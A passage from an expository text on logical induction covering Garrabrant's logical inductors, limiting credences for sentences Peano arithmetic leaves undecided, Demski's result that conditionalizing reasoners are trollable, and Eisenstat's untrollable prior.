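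If the price kept falling below 0.09, a trader could buy at those times and gain at least 0.01 per share on average, because about one share in ten would pay out. The trader must wait for earlier digits to be computed before risking more money, but it can wait as long as necessary. Once a particular digit is computed, the credence in the claim about it goes to 0 or 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues assume without proof that the digits of π look random in this sense. Under that assumption, their criterion distinguishes two bettors whom Gaifman's local axioms treat alike. A bettor who always gives credence 0.9 to a digit being 7, because they think 7 is lucky, would lose an average of 0.8 per share to a trader that sold at that price, while a bettor whose credences approach 1/10 would not.

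### Sentences that PA leaves open

*If PA neither proves nor refutes A, the limiting credence in A is strictly between 0 and 1.* If the limit were 0, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on. Together the shares would cost less than 1. Since PA does not refute A, A would always be true in some surviving row, and in such rows the shares would eventually be worth more than any given amount. If PA does not refute A, the limit is also at least a constant times 2⁻ᵏ, where k is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints A.

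The consistency of PA is one of these open sentences. The theorem does not determine where between 0 and 1 its credence converges, and the limit need not be high. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the credence on day n that no PA proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction converges to 1. A logical inductor's credence therefore approaches 1 for each finite part of the claim but not for the whole claim. This violates the Gaifman condition. Mercier and colleagues showed that every definable function meeting the proof standard violates it.

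If a machine never halts but PA cannot prove this, the limiting credence that it halts is above 0, while the credence on day n that it halts within f(n) steps goes to 0.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests a use for such credences. Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate if each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. A program that encounters unfamiliar code may have to act before it finds a proof either way, and logical induction offers a precise way to assign and revise a degree of confidence in the meantime.

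### No guarantee for a given day

These theorems concern what happens as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore give every sentence credence 0 on the 23rd day, or for the first trillion days, and still meet the criterion. So the criterion does not require any particular credence today in Peirce's Law, or in the one digit Savage's bettor has to bet on. The theorems provide some guarantees for regular patterns, but only from an unspecified day onward.

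No program can calculate, for every theorem, how long its credence will take to get close to 1. Suppose that, given any sentence A and margin ε, a program could calculate a day after which the credence in A would always exceed 1 − ε if PA proves A. We could then decide whether PA proves A by running two searches in parallel. The first would look for a proof of A. The second would try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the calculated one on which the credence was at most 1 − ε. If PA proves A, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If PA does not prove A, the limit of the credence is below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. This is impossible because theoremhood in PA is undecidable.

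The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To enforce the budgets, it checks the possible combinations of truth values for all the sentences the traders have traded, and it finds prices by brute-force search. It protects its credences against polynomial-time traders by using much more time than they have. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an uncomputable ideal that has influenced practical methods of combining forecasts.

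Users also cannot direct the algorithm to a particular question, for example by telling it to concentrate on sentences related to Goldbach's conjecture. It does not weigh the value of an answer against the computation needed to find it, as Hacking's bettor did with the multiplication. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also acknowledge that the way the algorithm revises its credences is not very transparent. It recalculates the prices each day, and the new prices need not match the credences that conditionalizing on the latest theorem would give.

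### Misleading a reasoner with true proofs

A simpler way to learn from proofs would be to start with a computable, propositionally coherent credence function and conditionalize on each theorem as its proof arrives. Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) that someone can push such a reasoner's credences up and down forever just by choosing which theorems to present. The simplest version of the argument is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant.

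Assume that the function gives positive credence to every sentence that PA does not refute, and let A be a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. Some theorem T must have a credence of at most 0.6 given A. If every theorem instead had a credence above 0.6 given A, every sentence that PA refutes would have one below 0.4. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing these credences to within 0.05, but no program can separate them.

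We can now present the reasoner with "if A then T", which is a theorem because T is. This removes the credence in "A and not-T" and leaves the credence in not-A unchanged, so it multiplies the odds of A against not-A by c(T given A), which is at most 0.6. The resulting function satisfies the same assumptions, so we can repeat the step with another theorem. Five rounds bring a credence of 0.5 below 0.08. We can raise the credence in A instead by finding a theorem U with a credence of at most 0.6 given not-A and presenting "if not-A then U".

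The trick works because the reasoner has not recognized most consequences of A. Each newly discovered consequence rules out some of the ways A seemed possible, and so counts against A. Demski compares this to losing confidence in the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, after learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom implies that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size.

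Even without such an adversary, a mathematician could cause the same swings through an unlucky choice of what to prove next. Credences in sentences that PA can settle can also swing until those sentences are proved or disproved. Logical inductors avoid endless swings, since their credences converge for any computable order of proofs.

### Eisenstat's reply

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes Sam Eisenstat's way to keep conditionalization and still converge. It starts from a version of Demski's prior that requires the kept sentences to be consistent only by the rules of propositional logic. A truth table can check this, so a program can compute the credences to any accuracy. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the random sequence of kept sentences as a prediction of which proofs will arrive, and in what order. If the third proof to arrive proves B, the reasoner conditionalizes on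 "the third sentence in the sequence is B" instead of on B alone.

After each proof, the remaining draws work as before but must also be consistent with everything proved so far. If those theorems do not yet settle A by truth table, A could be the next sentence drawn. The credence in A is therefore at least the chance of drawing A, and at most 1 minus the chance of drawing not-A. These limits do not change as more theorems are proved. In the earlier example with four sentences, learning that A entails B lowered the credence in A from 1/2 to 3/8. Further theorems could lower it again, but not below 1/4 unless they refuted A.

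The credences also converge. For any sentence A, choose a finite list of sentences that includes A and is large enough that the draws will very probably settle A before they reach any sentence outside the list. The sentences on the list have finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some day the proofs have ruled out every combination they ever will. From then on, the credence in A can change only slightly.

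The limit depends on which sentences the prover eventually proves, but not on their order. If the prover eventually lists every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent relative to PA. *An Untrollable Mathematician* proves no counterpart to the theorems about learning patterns early, so it guarantees only that a sentence's credence stays within fixed bounds for that sentence until the sentence is settled. For a long sentence with a tiny chance of selection, those bounds are close to 0 and 1.
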